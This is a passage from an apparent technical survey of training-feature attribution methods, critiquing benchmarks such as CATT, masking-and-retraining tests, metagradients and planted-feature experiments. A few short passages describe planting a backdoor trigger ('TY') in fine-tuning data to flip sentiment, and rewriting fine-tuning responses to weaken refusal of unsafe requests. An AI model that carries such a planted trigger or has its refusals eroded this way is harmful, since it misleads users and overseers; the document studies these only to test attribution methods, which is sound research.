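The toxicity test by Jiao and colleagues shows why feature-level explanations would be useful. The first version mixed unsafe training examples with ordinary conversations. The second added examples that resembled the unsafe ones but contained safe responses, such as refusals of toxic requests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LESS's score on the largest model fell from 0.627 in the first version to 0.372 in the second. The score for similarity between the model's internal representations, which the researchers treat as a simple baseline,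 fell from 0.989 to 0.585. The scores of dedicated toxicity classifiers barely changed.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods are highly sensitive to similarities in style, even when the intent differs. For a training example that contains a toxic request and a refusal, a heatmap might show which of the two the example's influence score came from. Their benchmark could not grade that heatmap, because it accepts only one score per example.

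Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, come closer to a metric for features. They note that keyword search outperforms gradient-based methods on some fact-tracing benchmarks and does worse on others, and that these benchmarks differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Their benchmark, CATT, changes one property at a time. They fine-tune a language model on invented facts, so the model can only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. They then measure what fraction of a fact's N supporting documents are among the N documents ranked most influential.

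Repeating a fact across documents made it harder to trace. On one of the two tasks, TRAK found about 90% of the correct documents when each fact had a single document, but less than 10% when each had 50. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's result to nearly zero.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues split the influence scores into token scores. They found that a few tokens carried most of the useful signal, which was lost when the method averaged over the whole document. The usual loss function made this worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, then

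gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other one, so the tokens that the model has learned best receive almost no influence. These may be the very tokens that state the fact.

In one setting with 50 documents per fact, switching the loss to the negative log-odds and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document raised the fraction of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. For one document, changing the loss alone moved the highest scores from irrelevant item names to the words that matched the answer. The document rose from rank 1,499 to 12 out of 1,500.

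CATT provides some indirect evidence about the token scores, because they affect the result here. If the scores were pure noise, selecting the highest ones should not help. But shuffling the scores among each document's tokens would not change the ten highest scores, their average, or the document's rank. The benchmark therefore shows that the correct documents contain high-scoring tokens, but it doesn't test whether those are the right tokens.

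Yu and colleagues also tested their changes by retraining on an existing dataset. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's factual accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. This is good evidence for the document ranking, but they removed whole documents, so they did not test whether the highlighted tokens were responsible.

### Inherited errors

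Any error in an influence score carries over to the training-feature explanation built on it. In the domain mismatch test on MNIST, influence functions never ranked an image with the mark first, so even a perfect feature attribution method could not have highlighted the mark on the top-ranked images.

Suppose a tester covers the highlighted patch in the top training image and retrains the model, and the test prediction barely changes. The image may not have affected the prediction, in which case covering any other patch would have made no difference either. Or the image may have affected it, but the heatmap highlighted the wrong part.

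A feature's credit can be the same whether a method gets the influence score wrong or divides it wrongly among the features. In the ridge example, the correct influence score for (2, 0) is 2.0, and all of it belongs to the first feature. One method might give the point a score of 0.8 and assign all of it to the first feature. Another might give the correct score but assign only 40% of it to that feature. Both produce a credit of 0.8. A third method might give a score of 4.0 and assign half of it to the first feature, which produces the correct credit of 2.0 because the two errors cancel.

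A tester can separate the two sources of error by changing one part at a time, for instance by applying one feature attribution method to several influence scores, or several feature attribution methods to one influence score. In a small model, the tester can also replace the influence score with the actual effect of retraining. Any remaining error must come from the feature attribution.

An explanation can be wrong even if its influence score passes the metrics in this section and its heatmap passes separate checks run through a wrapper around Quantus. For the test point (0, 3), the influence of the training point (0, c) with label 2 on the prediction is −3(0.8c − 2)c/5, which is 0.48 at the actual value, c = 2. Suppose a method instead uses 0.12c², where c is the second feature of any training point. This also gives 0.48 at c = 2, and both formulas give zero for the two training points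 on the first axis. The two formulas therefore assign the same influence score to every training point, so no whole-example metric can distinguish them.

A gradient heatmap depends on how the score changes when c changes, which whole-example metrics never test. At c = 2, the slope of the first formula is −0.72, which matches the effect of a tiny edit followed by retraining. The slope of the second is +0.48, so its heatmap has the wrong sign, even though the heatmap describes the second formula's influence score perfectly and that score passes every whole-example test that the correct one passes.

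## What do masking and retraining tests show?

An experimenter can test the scores given to a training example's features by changing some of those features, training on the changed example, and measuring how the test prediction changes. Bacha and George ran a small version of this test on their own heatmaps.

### One training step on a masked image

They trained a small convolutional network for 10 epochs on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held back the other 5,000. They then paired each of 50 randomly chosen test images with the 20 held-back images that had the highest gradient cosine similarity to it, which gave 1,000 pairs.

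For each pair, they computed a smoothed heatmap on the held-back image, kept the k% of pixels with the highest scores, and replaced the rest with the dataset mean. They took a single gradient step on the masked image and recorded how much the loss on the test image changed. For comparison, they repeated this with a random k% of the pixels kept instead. If the heatmap finds the pixels that help the test prediction, keeping the top pixels should lower the test loss more than keeping random ones, so the first change in loss minus the second should be negative.

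| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, random pixels | Change in test loss, top pixels | Gap | 95% interval of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 | −0.116 to −0.030 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 | −0.215 to −0.108 |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 | −0.164 to −0.068 |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 | −0.147 to −0.059 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.100 to −0.015 |
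| 60% | −0.031 | −0.086 | −0.055 | −0.096 to −0.013 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 | −0.057 to +0.016 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 | 0 |

The top pixels did better at every level up to 70%, where the difference was no longer statistically significant. At 100%, both versions are the complete image, so they cannot differ.

The largest gap, at 20% of pixels, reflects both the benefit of training on the top pixels and the harm of training on random ones. Training on the random pixels raised the test loss by 0.083, which accounts for about half of the gap. An image with a fifth of its pixels scattered over a flat background looks unlike anything in the training data, and a training step that links such an image to a label can damage the network.

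The results for the top pixels are also odd. The complete image lowers the test loss by 0.218. Restoring the top 10% of pixels gives 72% of that reduction, but restoring the top 30% gives only 19%, so adding pixels that the heatmap ranks above most of the image removes most of the benefit. The masks themselves probably cause this, since the effect of restoring random pixels also swings from −0.083 to +0.083 between the 10% and 20% levels.

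### What the gap establishes

Bacha and George masked images that the network had never trained on, so those images can't have contributed to its predictions. The test measures what the network would learn from a new image, whereas the heatmaps are supposed to explain what it learned from its training images. There is a good practical reason to use unseen images, because a network that has trained on the complete image has already learned from the pixels that the mask hides. But the paper describes the experiment as masking training images and retraining, which is much more than taking one training step on one unseen image.

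A single step is also very close to what gradient cosine similarity already computes, because the score's formula comes from just such a step. With a learning rate of η and a gradient of g_masked on the masked image, the test loss changes by approximately

−η ‖g_test‖ ‖g_masked‖ S

where S is the gradient cosine similarity between the masked image and the test image. For a given pair, η and ‖g_test‖ are the same for every mask. Only S and the length of the masked image's gradient can vary. Since the heatmap is the derivative of S, the test mostly checks whether the heatmap describes its own influence score. It can't show whether that score describes training.

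Gradient cosine similarity is designed to exclude the length of the gradient, but that length still affects the test. A mask that makes an image hard to recognize will usually increase the network's loss on it, which lengthens the gradient and amplifies the effect of the step in either direction. This may explain some of the swings in the table.

Random pixels are a weak baseline. Gradient cosine similarity tends to select images of the test image's own class, so for a picture of a ship, most of the 20 selected images will probably show ships. Any heatmap that outlines the ship will leave a recognizable ship with the label "ship", and random pixels will not. An ordinary heatmap of the selected image, which doesn't depend on the test image, might therefore also beat random pixels. The experiment therefore doesn't test Bacha and George's claim that their heatmaps depend on the test image.

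Better baselines include the heatmap computed for a different test image, an ordinary heatmap, and the same mask shape moved to another part of the picture. Each would take only 1,000 more gradient steps per value of k. A mask made of connected patches leaves a more natural picture than one made of scattered dots, so moving the mask would also show how much of the gap comes from its shape.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. They treat the 1,000 pairs as independent, but each test image appears in 20 of them. If the gaps for pairs with the same test image have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average gap is larger by a factor of

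1 + (20 − 1)ρ

Bacha and George don't report ρ, but we can calculate how large a correlation would make each result non-significant. The gap at 20% stays significant for ρ up to about 0.42, and the gaps at 30% and 40% do so up to about 0.24. The gap at 10% stops being significant above 0.10, and those at 50% and 60% above only 0.04. Some correlation is likely, because all 20 pairs share the same test gradient, so the results from 20% to 40% are fairly solid but the others are doubtful.

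So the heatmaps contain real information about the effect of one more training step. But the experiment covers only images that help a prediction. Much of the method's appeal is in explaining errors, which depends on images that harm a prediction.

### Editing activations, responses and features

Three other studies use interventions relevant to the same question, but they differ in what they edit. Two of them change the model's training data.

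*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of training-feature attribution called MOSAIC to explain the outputs of models that process images and text together. MOSAIC translates the model's internal representation into 8,192 *latents*, which are sparse features that each ideally correspond to one concept, such as "bottle". It divides a training example's influence among the latents, then divides each latent's share among the example's words and image patches.

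For each test input, one study ranked the latents by their total influence across the retrieved training examples, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. In a Gemma model that answers questions about photographs, switching off the top 256 latents changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% when the latents were ranked by how active they were. Keeping only the top 64 latents preserved the original answer in 75.0% of cases, compared with 48.3% for the ranking by activity. Ranking by activity is a much harder baseline to beat than a random ranking, so these results are good evidence that the influential latents matter to the model.

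But the experiment changes the activations inside a finished model, with no further training. It doesn't edit a training example or its features. Like the metrics for whole examples, it can't check where in a training example the influence comes from, because a latent's rank depends only on the sum of its contributions over all words and patches. Yao and colleagues list stronger validation against retraining as future work.

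Their choice of influence score shows why such a reference would help. They tried several ways to approximate the Hessian. With one of them, running the solver for 10 steps and for 160 steps produced top-ten lists of influential examples that had no example in common. Another gave nearly identical rankings when they estimated it from separate samples of data, with a correlation of 0.993, but it barely changed the direction of the test gradient, so the score was little more than plain gradient similarity. They could not judge from stability alone whether the Hessian correction was useful.

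In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and used influence functions to find the training examples that should most strengthen or weaken a behavior, mainly declining to answer unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses while keeping the instructions. All runs for a given model started from the same base model and used the same data order.

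Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. In a further experiment on refusing unsafe requests, the original model scored 0.841 on the benchmark HarmBench, where higher is safer. Doubling the weight of examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that should have weakened it raised the score to 0.863. Rewriting the examples' responses to discourage refusal had a much larger effect. It lowered the score to 0.416 when applied to the examples that should have strengthened refusal, and to 0.631 when applied to random examples.

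These interventions act on whole examples or whole responses. Rewriting a response in effect changes the label and leaves the input features as they were. Luo and colleagues also point out that rewriting does not test what the influence score predicts, because the score concerns a small change in the weight of the original example. They come closer to testing a prediction when they recompute the influence scores with the rewritten responses and the original model. The scores of examples rewritten to encourage abstention shifted upward, and retraining on such examples increased abstention. The two results agree only in overall direction, and they don't show which words in a response were responsible.

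The study still gives reason for caution about testing heatmaps by retraining. If deleting an entire influential example has no reliable effect, hiding the highlighted part of it may have none either, even if the heatmap is right. If replacing content has a large effect, the new content may be the cause rather than the loss of the old. In several of the models, rewriting supposedly helpful examples also had a large effect early in training that later faded, so a test's result can depend on when the tester stops training.

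Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, edit the features themselves. Their aim is to remove sensitive information, such as personal names in a spam filter's training emails, without retraining the model. They change the affected features in all the relevant examples and update the parameters by

−H⁻¹ (Σ gradients on the edited examples − Σ gradients on the original examples)

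This is the influence function applied to an edited training example. In the ridge model, it estimates that setting the second feature of (0, 2) to zero would lower w₂ from 0.8 to 0.64, but retraining would lower it to zero.

For models like this one, whose loss has a single minimum, we can detect the error without retraining. The gradient of the total loss on the edited data is zero only at the retrained solution, and here it is 0.64. Warnecke and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of this gradient, which grows with the square of both the total change to the features and the number of examples changed. The guarantee is therefore strongest for small edits to a few examples. No such guarantee exists for deep networks, for which Warnecke and colleagues rely on experiments.

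They also prove that, if a model begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, setting a feature to zero in every training example and retraining is equivalent to dropping the feature from the dataset. This justifies using zero as the replacement value, but only when the feature is removed from every example, so it doesn't cover masking part of one photograph.

Of the three studies, only this one edits input features and compares the result with retraining on the edited data. It checks that the model has lost the information and remains accurate, but not whether the scores for a single prediction are right, so it doesn't validate training-feature attribution. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) adds that the approach suits tabular data but offers no effective solution for image features. A column such as "age" means the same thing in every row, but the pixel in a given position can show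 a sheep in one photograph and the sky in another.

### How many training runs would it take?

Masking pixels and retraining properly takes a lot of compute. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) call retraining the gold standard for training data attribution but computationally prohibitive for large language models. They used 256 subsets of the pretraining data per model to obtain reference results for four small models, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters. That was enough only for the linear datamodeling score, a metric that scores whole examples, and the best method reached just 0.16 to 0.18.

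Masking part of one example is harder to test because the effect is smaller, while the variation between training runs stays the same. Let σ be the standard deviation of the test output between runs on identical data, and let δ be the mask's effect on the average output. If we train n models with the mask and n without it, the difference between the two averages estimates δ with a standard error of σ√(2/n).

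At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.960 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that happening (a power of 80%), the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.802 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (σ/δ)²

For a shift of one tenth of a standard deviation, σ/δ is 10 and n is 2 × 7.85 × 100, or about 1,570 runs per condition. The number falls quickly as the effect grows:

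| Shift, as a fraction of the standard deviation between runs | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 157,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 1 | about 16 |

A small network can train on CIFAR-10 in about three to five minutes on one modern graphics processor. Comparing one heatmap's mask with a random mask would take 3,140 runs, or 7 to 11 days. Repeating this for each of Bacha and George's 1,000 pairs would take 18 to 30 years.

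The total number of runs could be much lower if the tester only wanted to know whether the heatmaps beat random masks on average. The tester could then average runs across pairs, and two runs per pair and condition might be enough to detect an average shift of one tenth of a standard deviation. A positive result would not show that any particular heatmap is right. The estimate of two runs also assumes a fairly large effect. The network trains on 45,000 images, and hiding part of one of them could easily shift a prediction by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

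Using the same starting parameters and data order for a pair of runs, one with the mask and one without, can also reduce the number of pairs needed. If the two runs' outputs have a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed is the number in the table multiplied by (1 − r). With a correlation of 0.9, 157 pairs would be enough instead of 1,570. But small changes to the data can make two training runs diverge, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn, and the correlation may then be low.

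Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take this idea to its limit. They split the average squared error of an attribution method's prediction into two parts:

average error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

No method can reduce the second part, because it doesn't depend on the choice of training data. But it can be removed by fixing every random choice in training, so that the same data always produce the same model. A single retraining then shows exactly how this specific model would have turned out with different data, though each edit to the data still needs its own run.

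### Derivatives through training

If training is a fixed sequence of calculations, we can differentiate its result with respect to any of its inputs, including the pixels of the training images. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) did this in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*. They started with ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted the pixels until a model trained on those ten images did well on 10,000 real handwritten digits.

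The chain rule gives the derivative as a sum with one term for each training step. Each term is the feature's effect on that step multiplied by the step's effect on the final output. In the ridge model, for example, if w₂ starts at zero and training runs for two steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes to 0.4 and then 0.6, and the prediction for the test point (0, 3) is 1.8.

If the second feature of the training point (0, 2) increases slightly while the label stays at 2, the first step moves w₂ further by 0.2 per unit of increase. The second step halves that change to 0.1 and adds 0.04, for a total of 0.14. Multiplying by the test point's value of 3 gives a change in the prediction of +0.42 per unit.

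Applied to the weight of 0.6, the influence function gives a derivative of −0.24 because it assumes that training has reached its minimum. The true slope at the minimum is −0.72, but after two steps a larger feature still raises the prediction because it makes the model learn faster. A heatmap based on the influence function would therefore have the wrong sign. The derivative through training would reveal this error without any retraining.

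For a real network, the calculation is limited by memory, because it runs backward through training and needs the model's state at every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that the most direct approach would take terabytes of storage even for a toy model trained on handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. This makes it possible to compute exact derivatives for models with billions of parameters.

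Ilyas and Engstrom used REPLAY to differentiate a model's output with respect to the weight of each training example. They used these derivatives to predict how the output would change if they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97. The calculation for one CIFAR-10 test image takes about 15 minutes, or three to five times as long as training the network once.

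The same approach could supply a reference for heatmaps. Engstrom and colleagues already treat the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about 3 million numbers, as variables. One backward calculation gives the derivative of a test output with respect to all of them, which amounts to a heatmap for each training image. At 15 minutes per test image, the 50 test images used by Bacha and George would take about half a day. A tester could then measure how well heatmaps that take less computation agree with the exact ones.

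An exact derivative would be far better than one step on an unseen image, but the accuracy figures come from removing whole examples and may not hold for pixels. Derivatives also describe only small changes. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, and blanking out a pixel is a large change for that pixel. An exact derivative is therefore a good reference for heatmaps of sensitivity, but not for shares of the prediction or for the effect of covering a region.

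The derivatives are also useless if training is too erratic. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often give infinite or unhelpful derivatives, because a slight change to the data can change the derivative completely. To find smoother routines, they train on the original images and on two versions with increasing amounts of the same small perturbation, then check whether increasing the perturbation keeps moving the trained parameters in the same direction. Changes such as widening the network or scaling down its output help, but slightly reduce accuracy.

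The reference then describes a network trained with the smoother routine, which may have learned from its data differently from the network someone wants to understand. Ilyas and Engstrom's workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and only then start differentiating, but the derivatives then leave out whatever the network learned during those first steps. Because all the random choices are fixed, the derivatives also describe only a single training run. A tester who wants the average over possible runs has to repeat the whole calculation with other random choices.

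## What do tests with known or planted features show?

Retraining measures the effect of a training feature, but each measurement is slow and noisy. Experimenters can mostly avoid these problems by choosing a case where they already know what the model learned. If a model relies on a pattern it learned from its training data, a good explanation should highlight that pattern in the training examples. Earlier research may have found the pattern in an existing dataset, or the experimenter may plant it, as with the red squares on the sheep photographs.

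This reasoning assumes that the model relies on the pattern and that it learned the pattern from the examples the explanation marks. The studies below differ in how well they check each assumption.

### Film ratings and shared words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the fullest early test. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which a model can use instead of judging the prose. They trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 others that all contained a rating.

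The first experiment edited the test reviews to check that the model used the ratings. Deleting the rating changed the predicted sentiment of 9% of the reviews. Subtracting the rating from 10, so that a 9 became a 1, changed 34%. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38%. The model therefore responded to ratings, but for most reviews the prose was enough to keep the prediction the same.

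Each method then returned five tokens per test review, which counted as a hit if at least one was a number from 1 to 10. Ordinary feature attribution took the tokens from the test review. Most of the combined methods pooled the top tokens of the most and least influential training reviews and returned the five most frequent. The discriminator variants returned their highest-weighted words.

The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often predict that it does when the two sentences share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained on 10,000 sentence pairs from a standard dataset and tested on 1,000 pairs from HANS, a dataset designed to expose this tendency. In HANS, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. For example, "The banker is tall" does not follow from "The banker is in a tall building". Because of this overlap, an ordinary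 heatmap on the test pair can't reveal the pattern. For test pairs that the model got wrong, a method's result counted as a hit if its top token in a retrieved training pair appeared in both of that pair's sentences.

| Method | Hits on film ratings | Hits on shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradients on the test review | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% | not applicable |
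| Relative influence, all tokens weighted equally | 0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence with gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence with integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence with discriminator | 48% | not tested |
| Similarity with gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity with discriminator | 99% | not tested |

Four training-feature methods have results on both tasks. Relative influence with gradients is the best of them on film ratings (98%) and the worst on shared words (37.9%), while similarity with integrated gradients goes from worst (53%) to best (80.9%). The rank correlation between the two sets of results is −0.8. Four methods are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks also score different things (a list pooled over many training reviews, or one token in one training pair).

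The top score on film ratings is weak evidence for token-level explanations, because the discriminator only finds words that are common in training reviews similar to the test review. Every test review contained a rating, so the similar training reviews may have contained ratings too. Ordinary integrated gradients also found the rating in 78% of cases without using the training data. With only 100 test reviews, the difference between 98% and 99% is one review.

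The results on shared words have a different weakness, because they depend partly on which training pairs a method selects and not only on which tokens it highlights. Relative influence scores 32.0% even when it weights all tokens equally, because the training pairs it selects contain more shared words than random pairs do. Adding token scores raises the result by only six to eight points. The study has no equal-weight baseline for similarity, which may select pairs with even more shared words. If 70% of the tokens in those pairs were shared words, highlighting tokens at random would score about 70%.

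Both premises are also open to doubt here. For HANS, Pezeshkpour and colleagues presume that shared words caused the model's mistakes. For the film reviews, they edited only test reviews, which doesn't show where the model learned to use ratings. BERT may already have linked "9/10" with praise during its earlier training on general text. A better check would be to delete the ratings from the training reviews, retrain the model, and repeat the edits. If just as many predictions changed, an explanation would be wrong to highlight the ratings in the training reviews.

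The same researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an explanation and testing the features it identified. On a set of tweets labeled for hate speech, training-feature attribution returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking one of these tokens in test tweets changed between 5% and 33% of the predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Ordinary feature attribution returned a list that included "the" and ":", and masking its tokens changed 7% to 14% of predictions. Both lists contain tokens that affect predictions on test tweets, but masking can't show which list better describes what the model learned from the training tweets.

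### A feature that the test image lacks

Ordinary feature attribution could find the film ratings because they were in the test reviews. Bacha and George made this impossible in their red-square experiment by putting the square only in the training photographs of sheep.

The network labeled one test image of a sheep as a cow. Grad-CAM, a common method for making ordinary heatmaps, mostly highlighted the animal in that image, while the heatmap on the most influential training photograph highlighted the square.

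This is the clearest demonstration of what training-feature attribution can add, but it is a single example. A gradient heatmap might highlight a bright square with sharp edges even if the network ignored it, and one picture can't rule that out.

The picture also doesn't show whether the square makes the top training photograph more or less helpful for recognizing the test sheep. The photograph as a whole should help, but the square seems more likely to make it less helpful, because a network that can use the square has less need to learn what a sheep looks like. The experiment checks only the location of the highlight, so a heatmap with every sign reversed could pass.

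In an appendix to the same paper, Bacha and George took images of dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10 and added a colored square to some of the dog images. They trained a small network at each of 17 proportions of marked dogs, from none to all, and tested it on ships with the square added. As the proportion of marked dogs grew, the network labeled more of these ships as dogs.

At each setting, the researchers took five marked ships and the ten most harmful training images for each, and measured what fraction of the top 10% of heatmap pixels fell inside the square. This fraction also rose with the share of marked dogs. This design is a better test than a single planted case because the explanation has to change as the model's behavior changes.

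However, the rise may only reflect how many of the harmful images have the square, which probably increases as more dog images have it. Suppose a method puts 60% of its top pixels on the square whenever an image has one, no matter how much the network relies on it. If harmful images had the square as often as dog images in general, the average would rise from 3% when 5% of dog images have it to 57% when 95% do. Harmful images may well have the square more often than that, since the test ships have it. Averaging only over images with the square would settle whether this explains the rise.

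These test images of ships also contain the square, so an ordinary heatmap could have found it. The appendix experiment is therefore an easier test than the sheep experiment, which has no quantitative results.

### Planted facts and trigger words

Features are easy to plant in a language model's training data, because an experimenter can insert a false fact or a trigger word and know exactly which tokens were added. Recent studies have used planted features mainly to test whether methods identify the right training examples as a whole.

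Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 900 ordinary examples and 100 false ones. In one version, the false examples replaced silver (Ag) with sodium (Na), and in another they replaced Canada with Korea. The trained models repeated the error on 78% to 87% of the test questions. The paper's attribution method, RepT, compares the model's internal representations and their gradients. On average, at least 90% of the ten training examples it ranked highest were false.

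Li and colleagues show one case for individual tokens. When asked which element has atomic number 47, a model outputs "Na", and the heatmaps on two training examples, one of them about a Roman silver coin, highlight "Na". They conclude that this token is the direct cause of the error. They don't report how often the false word got the highest score across all 100 planted examples, though they could have counted this.

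In another experiment, they put the trigger "TY" at the start of the instruction in 5% of the training examples and changed the sentiment of the responses. The trigger then worked more than 99% of the time. This would have been a harder test, but RepT scores only the tokens in the response, so its heatmap could not mark the trigger.

*Daunce* (2025) also plants a trigger word and retrieves whole examples. The trigger tends to appear between a subject and a verb in the examples retrieved for GPT-4.1 nano, and between a possessive and a noun in those retrieved for GPT-4o mini. These observations come from reading the examples, not from a score. Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on models that process images and text, mainly by switching off latents, and did not plant a feature.

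Yu and colleagues came closest to a token-level score in a separate analysis of CATT, the benchmark of invented facts, where they looked at which tokens ranked highest. Some of these facts are about invented functions that always return the same answer, and both the function's name and its answer are new tokens.

The researchers compared answer tokens' share of the ten highest-scoring positions in a document with their share of all positions. With the usual loss, a simple gradient method placed answer tokens in the top ten 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as chance would. With the negative log-odds loss, it placed them there 5.1 to 11 times as often as chance. If answer tokens made up 5% of a document, they would fill about a quarter to a half of the top ten positions with the negative log-odds loss.

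That is a large increase, but the count covers every pairing of a question with a document, and with 50 facts, only about one pairing in 50 involves a document that states the fact in question. The increase therefore shows only that the scores favor answer tokens in general, not that they pick out the right answer. Whether the scores should favor answers at all depends on what they are meant to estimate. No other type of token, including the function's name, appeared more than 1.4 times as often as chance. But deleting the name from a document would destroy the fact as surely as deleting the answer, so these scores would be poor estimates of the effect of deletion and retraining.

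### A known pattern may not be the cause

A planted pattern is useful only if the model learns it. In the planted-mark test for whole examples, one network mostly ignored the mark. Yu and colleagues guard against this more carefully than the other studies. Some of their invented facts are rules that send objects to one of two queues. Each object has four properties, only one of which matters. Accuracy alone could mislead, because a model might give every object in a category the same answer and still be right half the time. They therefore also measure

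selectivity = P(answer changes when the deciding property changes) − P(answer changes when another property changes)

Models trained on one document per rule had 55% accuracy and 12% selectivity, so the comparison excludes them. With 50 documents per rule, accuracy was 96% and selectivity was 90%. The benchmark includes models trained on three documents per rule, which had 39% selectivity. These models follow the rules only partly, so even a correct explanation should not always point to the rule.

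With natural facts, the supposedly known answer can be far from correct. Yu and colleagues used retraining to test TRAK on an existing dataset that lists the training examples that state each fact. Removing all 11,522 examples listed for 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples chosen by TRAK with the new loss lowered it by 40 points, though these included on average just 24% of the examples listed for each fact. Some of the larger drop was wider damage, since accuracy on related facts also fell by about 12 points. But TRAK would have lost marks on a test based on the list, even though the examples it found mattered more.

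A model that uses a planted pattern usually uses other features too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the networks still recognized dogs without the square until almost all the dogs in the training set had one, so they had learned both the square and the dog. A correct heatmap should then divide the credit between the two in unknown proportions, and one with all its top pixels inside the square would be wrong.

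Planting a feature makes it much more likely that the marked region matters to the model's prediction. But Sarpong and Commey note that, with localization metrics in general, a heatmap can match the marked region perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

### Passing without explaining

Planted patterns tend to be simple. A red square has the same color and position in every photograph, and a false fact contains one wrong word. Natural shortcuts can be spread across an image, like a grassy background, or can depend on a relation between words, as in HANS.

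A program can also find simple patterns without explaining anything. For example, a program that highlights the pixels in each training photograph that differ most from the average photograph would probably mark the red square nearly every time, even though it uses neither the network nor the test image. For planted facts, a program could highlight every word that also appears in the model's answer, and it would find "Na" in all the examples about silver.

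Yu and colleagues tested BM25, a standard keyword search that never uses the trained model, on finding whole documents. It found 96% to 100% of the correct documents on average across their three settings, while most of the attribution methods did far worse with their usual scores. BM25 can't explain what the model learned, since it would return the same documents for a model that had learned nothing.

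To detect these programs, one could train a second network as a control, with the square on equal proportions of the sheep and cow photographs so that it doesn't help predict the label. A program that looks for unusual pixels will highlight the square in the same photograph for both networks, but a faithful heatmap should highlight it much less for the second. None of the studies above reports this control for training heatmaps.

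A method's success with one planted pattern is also weak evidence that it will succeed with another. Exact TracIn, which adds up gradient products over several stages of training, found all the correct documents for the invented functions when used with Yu and colleagues' new loss. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, it found 6%, while a simple gradient product with the ten highest token scores found 99%. On the queue rules, TracIn was slightly ahead, with 35% against 31%. These scores are for whole documents, but the methods' mistakes carry over to any feature scores built on them.

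### Why planted features are still worth using

Despite these problems, tests with planted features are among the few cases where anyone knows what the explanation of a deep network's prediction should contain. Derivatives through training give an exact reference, but only for tiny edits to the features. Masking features and retraining gives noisy results that depend on the replacement value. With a planted feature, the experimenter decides what the model can learn, can check whether the model learned it, and can vary how much the model relies on it. This needs only a few training runs, and the expected explanation doesn't come from another attribution method.

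The reply is strongest when a method fails. A network might label sheep as cows only because they lack a red square. If a method's heatmaps on the training sheep never mark the square, the method has missed the cause in a case simpler than most real ones. The tester first has to check that the method retrieved photographs with the square, or supply one. A pass is weaker evidence, because a method can pass by detecting anything unusual.

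The experiments control for different things. Because the functions are invented, the model cannot have learned them earlier, and the 17 settings for the dogs test whether the explanation changes with the model. Nobody has yet combined both of these checks with the control for uninformative squares, or run several training-feature methods on the same planted images. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared several methods on the same texts and planted words in reviews for a small user study, but their main comparison used patterns already in the data.

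## Can tests for explanations of similarity be reused?

Planted features provide known answers because the experimenter controls what the model can learn. Researchers who study similarity models get known answers by training a network to make a comparison that has an obvious explanation. A similarity model takes two inputs, such as two photographs or a photograph and a caption, and returns one number for how alike they are. An influence score also turns two inputs into one number, so tests for explanations of similarity might be reusable for explanations of influence.

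Many similarity models turn each input into a list of hidden features φ and take the inner product of the two lists:

y(x, x′) = Σₘ φₘ(x) φₘ(x′)

The influence score in DualXDA, the method of Yolcu and colleagues, is such an inner product multiplied by a coefficient. Gradient cosine similarity is the inner product of two gradients, each scaled to length 1.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* uses the linear case to show why the explanation should concern pairs. If φ(x) = Wx, the similarity becomes

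y(x, x′) = Σᵢⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ

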